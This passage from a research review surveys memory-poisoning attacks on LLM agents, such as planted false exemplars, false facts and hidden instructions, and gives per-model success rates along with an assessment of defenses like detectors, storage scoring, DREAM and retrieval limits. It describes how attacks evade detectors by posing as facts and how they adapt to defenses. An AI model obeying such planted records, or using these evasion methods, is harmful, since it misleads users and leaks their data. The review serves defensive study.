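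Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the three outcomes into end-to-end rates, which ranged across models from 3% to 66% for related tasks and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones. The lowest related-task rate is close to the product of Claude's average rates, but the highest is well below GPT-5.4's product of 79%. Multiplying averages can mislead when the statements that are easiest to store are not the ones agents use most. For example, statements designed to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, yet every model used them more often than any other kind. But GPT-5.4 stored nearly everything, so this mismatch can explain only a few percentage points of its gap. The rest probably comes from differences between the runs used in the two calculations.

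### False exemplars, false facts and hidden instructions

An agent can act on a planted item without imitating anything. It does imitate when it follows a false exemplar, which is a record of an earlier task in which a harmful method appears to have worked. But if the item is a false fact, such as a new email address for a colleague, an agent that believes it will misdirect a message while doing its job as intended. If the item is a hidden instruction, an agent that follows it is obeying a command.

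The last two can overlap. A statement that the user always wants files sent to a certain place is phrased as a fact but works as an instruction. Many of the action items in *Hidden in Memory* were like this, while those aimed at conversation were mostly false facts about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute their results to models treating the items as useful background about the user. The use rates of 60–89% therefore reflect misplaced trust in the items more than imitation.

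Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false records in the memory of a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. Of the 110 records in the memory, 100 described sound methods and 10 presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven successes. For 12 ordinary requests, the software retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were false, so 9% of the memory supplied 48% of the retrieved records. The software searched the memory twice for each request, once by shared words and once by meaning, and kept the results of both, so a false record had to rank highly in only one search.

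Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they do not report how often it did. They measured only retrieval, using requests they wrote themselves. The poisoned records were almost certain to be stored, because they assumed an agent that runs code it finds in documentation.

The benchmark MPBench does measure what agents do afterward. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built it from 3,240 test cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attempt to plant an item, they checked the agent's memory for it. If they found it, they gave the agent a new request on a related subject and checked whether its response reflected the item. The table shows percentages.

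| Planted item | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False record of a past success | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| False fact | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| Direct instruction | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Conditional instruction | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Message repeated across sources | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| Task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58 | 62 |

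Dash and colleagues call the second measure for each agent a retrieval rate, but it covers both retrieval and action. For Hermes, it should be close to the chance of action alone, because Hermes loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. False exemplars were the least effective of the six kinds on Hermes, at 35%, while direct and conditional instructions reached 86% and 93%. This suggests that, at least for this model, a false example is less likely to be imitated than an instruction is to be obeyed. The comparison is loose, because the items differed in content as well as form.

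Copying was much stronger in other experiments. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against two known attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, which both plant an earlier question with a wrong solution. Without a defense, AgentPoison led agents using GPT-5.4-mini to carry out the attacker's action on every task from two sets of hospital records and on 60% of general-knowledge questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 62.5% and 37.5% on the two hospital sets and 80% on the general-knowledge questions.

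AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the memory and that the request contains a phrase the attacker chose. The first two conditions are therefore nearly certain to hold in most settings, so these rates come close to measuring how often the third holds. The hospital agent also reads its records as worked examples, which makes copying more likely. In MPBench, the new request only shared a subject with the planted record. Agents may therefore copy a false example almost every time when the example matches the task, and much less often when it is only related.

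Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, used emails and calendar invitations to plant facts and instructions in agents' memory, and compared five memory designs on four models. The agents acted on the planted item in about 60% of cases on average. ExpeL, the only design that stores trajectories, had the lowest rate, at 28–63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think agents treat trajectories as examples and stored facts as authoritative.

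The experiment doesn't show how ExpeL would respond to a false trajectory, because the planted emails didn't contain any. ExpeL also wasn't cautious in general. It complied 92% of the time when an ordinary prompt-injection attack put a command in its current context, while three of the other four designs almost never did. A better test would plant the same harmful action in one agent's memory as an exemplar, a fact or an instruction, and compare each version with a memory that lacks it.

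### How the design of the memory changes the risk

Memory systems differ in what they keep and what they return. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them over long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They hid one instruction in a tool result during the first task, then recorded whether the agent carried it out in any later task. They also had a second model repeatedly reword the instruction to suit each memory system. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna in series limited to one kind of work.

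| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved, revised wording | Acted on in later tasks, revised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 64.1 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 29.3 | 21.0 |
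| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 30.4 | 9.3 |

With the original wording, four of the systems stored almost every instruction, and the agent acted on about 23% of those it retrieved from each. The differences between these four came almost entirely from retrieval. Graphiti stores the whole session but returns short facts about how things are related, which often leave out the instruction. Mem0 stored fewer instructions, possibly because it has a model extract facts from each session.

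Revising the wording mainly affected the last condition. For Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, while action after retrieval rose from 24% to 64%. An agent's willingness to act on a record therefore depends partly on the wording. When Yang and colleagues tried the revised instructions on three other models, the order of the memory systems changed somewhat, but Graphiti still had the lowest rate of later action on every model.

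When an agent carries out the instruction, its memory may also store a record of that. Yang and colleagues traced whether the harmful content in later tasks came from the original entry or from entries written or rewritten afterward. With the revised wording, the share of harmful retrievals that included later entries rose by about 22 percentage points on average. They suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement or a precedent. If so, an agent that first obeyed the instruction may keep following it partly by imitating the records of its own compliance. Deleting only the later entries and rerunning the tasks would test this.

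Tests with a nearly empty memory overstate the danger to any single task. Yang and colleagues also ran tests in which they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the kinds of work, so the instruction was one record among many. A-MEM and Memora's rates of retrieving the instruction fell by more than 30 points compared with the same mixed tasks without those conversations. The agents acted on the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and those using Letta never did.

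Even if an agent rarely acts on a poisoned record, the chance that it does so at least once grows with the number of tasks. At a 5% chance per task, and with independent tasks, this passes 50% after 14 tasks. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of the task series.

The two agents in MPBench used the same model, but differences in their software made Hermes much easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes stored 67% of planted items on average and acted on 65% of those it stored, while OpenClaw stored 34% and acted on 17% of those. Hermes saves information more readily and loads it automatically, whereas OpenClaw retrieves it only if the model runs a memory search. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make a memory more useful also make it easier to poison.

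Some software uses a separate model to save memories, and the choice of model also affects how often it saves false statements. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false statement in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%.

### Keeping false items out

The simplest defense is an instruction not to save memories from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically refined such an instruction to resist their attack, then adapted the attack to it. The table shows how often each model saved false statements meant to influence conversation.

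| Model | No defense (%) | Refined instruction (%) | Refined instruction, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

The instruction worked almost perfectly against the original attack but failed badly for Kimi when the attack changed. With the document marked as untrusted and a simpler warning added, Kimi saved only 3% of the false statements in the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved 56%. No single prompt worked for every model. The models still saved what users directly asked them to remember, but the test didn't measure how much useful information from documents they stopped saving.

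Developers can also scan incoming text for attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built to find hidden commands. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with recognizable signals, such as commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past successes or procedures. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks removed nearly all of the difference between the two kinds, but it then caught only 48% of attacks with recognizable signals and 47% of the others.

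Torres and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they used GPT-5.4-mini as a detector. It flagged 85% of their emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that made the same point as a polite request or a statement of fact. A false exemplar contains no order, so screening for commands is better suited to attacks that rely on obedience than to those that rely on imitation.

Another approach is to judge each item by what it could do if the agent believed it. In Torres and colleagues' strictest policy, a model scores each item on seven points, including its potential for harm, its source and whether it contradicts other memories. Ordinary code then applies thresholds to the scores, and a second model checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. On three of the four models tested, this policy cut the share of poisoned records stored from nearly 100% to 15% on average. The fourth,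 Llama-3.1-8B, handled the checklist poorly and stored 77%.

Judging usefulness alone was much less effective. An existing filter of that kind let through 84% of the planted items on average. Selectively storing records of successful tasks, which helped the agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, protects against a false record only if the software checks the result itself, because the false record is marked as a success.

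### Tracing, filtering and repairing stored records

Srivastava and He propose that an agent attach a cryptographic signature to each record after completing a task and passing a check. The software would then ignore unsigned records. They did not test the idea. The signatures should stop an attacker who writes to the memory directly or gets a program to do so. They would help less when the agent itself saves a false statement from a document, unless the software signs only verified task results.

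Signing verified results wouldn't fully stop poisoned records from spreading as they do in MemoryDojo. An agent that follows a planted instruction while also completing the user's task would produce a genuine, successful record, and the software would sign it. To prevent this, the software would have to track which earlier records influenced each new one, as well as which program wrote it. The policy from Torres and colleagues includes an item's source as only one of seven scores, so its results don't show how much tracking the source helps by itself.

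Limiting retrieval reduces the number of tasks that a stored item can affect. In *Hidden in Memory*, a semantic search that returned the 15 closest records surfaced false statements about the user in 34–44% of unrelated conversations. Returning five lowered this to 3–6%. The shorter list made almost no difference for statements meant to influence an agent's actions, which surfaced in at least 98% of unrelated tasks with both list lengths. These statements apparently resembled any request to an agent more than the harmless records did. When a model chose which records were relevant, it retrieved these statements in only 13–19% of unrelated tasks. None of these methods kept the false items out of related tasks.

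A retrieval filter can screen for danger as well as relevance. Torres and colleagues had a model discard retrieved items that gave orders, contradicted trusted information or made unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strict storage policy, this reduced the attack's overall success to under 12% on average for three models and 20% for Llama. The defenses had little effect on ordinary work. With A-MEM, the match between the agents' answers and the reference answers fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents chose the right tools about as often as before. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defense. A filter that discards orders could also miss a false exemplar, though the check for untrusted sources might catch it.

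The defense that Liu and colleagues propose, called DREAM, repairs the memory after false records have entered it. Each record *i* gets a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its similarity to the new request:

$$\text{score}(q, i) = w_i \cos(v_q, v_i)$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the request and the record. DREAM repeatedly adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and calculates how stable the record is. It then lowers the weights of unusually unstable records until the software stops retrieving them. Keeping a suspect record from being retrieved has an advantage over labeling it as suspect, since a third of Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had visibly rejected.

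In one set of hospital tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2% and raised accuracy on harmless requests from 71% to 85%. Against MINJA, it cut the success rate from 91% to 2% and raised accuracy from 70% to 77%. On general-knowledge questions, MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time against DREAM. A model that audited the agent's work stopped MINJA completely on those questions, but with lower accuracy (52.5%, compared with 58.4% for DREAM). Liu and colleagues measured all these accuracies with false records in the memory, so the results don't show how DREAM affects accuracy when the memory is clean.

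DREAM's results are clearer than the reason for them. Liu and colleagues argue that false records are more fragile under noise, but noise with no preferred direction rotates all embeddings of the same length by the same amount on average, whatever the records contain. Two of the three parts of the stability score depend only on this rotation, and one of them is a function of the other. Removing only that part raised AgentPoison's success rate from 2% to 77%, yet removing both left it at 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The third part compares each record with the average of the whole memory. If false records stand out mainly by their position relative to that average, an attacker might avoid detection by placing them closer to ordinary records.

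### Training models to distrust their records

None of these experiments trained the agent's own model to resist false records, but the results for Claude give some idea of what training can do. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models the prompts and memory tools of other companies' assistants. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false statements under the Claude and Gemini setups than under its own. Claude still resisted most false statements meant to influence its actions, even in more permissive setups. Pulipaka and colleagues take this as a sign that its safety training is responsible. Claude also refused openly more often than the other models, which usually ignored the attempt.

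This resistance weakened once a statement was in Claude's memory. Claude stored only 6.5% of the statements meant to influence its actions, but it acted on 60% of those that the researchers placed there. It may have learned to distrust requests inside documents without learning to distrust its own records. Claude also failed to reject some documents. Pulipaka and colleagues manually tried 25 attacks that had already succeeded in Claude's public interface, and 24 worked.

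Training aimed at the last condition would have to make a model skeptical of some records while leaving it willing to use the rest. Ackerman and Panickssery's training against harmful exemplars and Wu and colleagues' training to reject unsuitable lessons suggest this is possible. But neither experiment included planted records designed to look useful. A record of someone skipping a validation step to save time may look like ordinary good advice, which would make it harder to recognize as harmful than an openly harmful reply.
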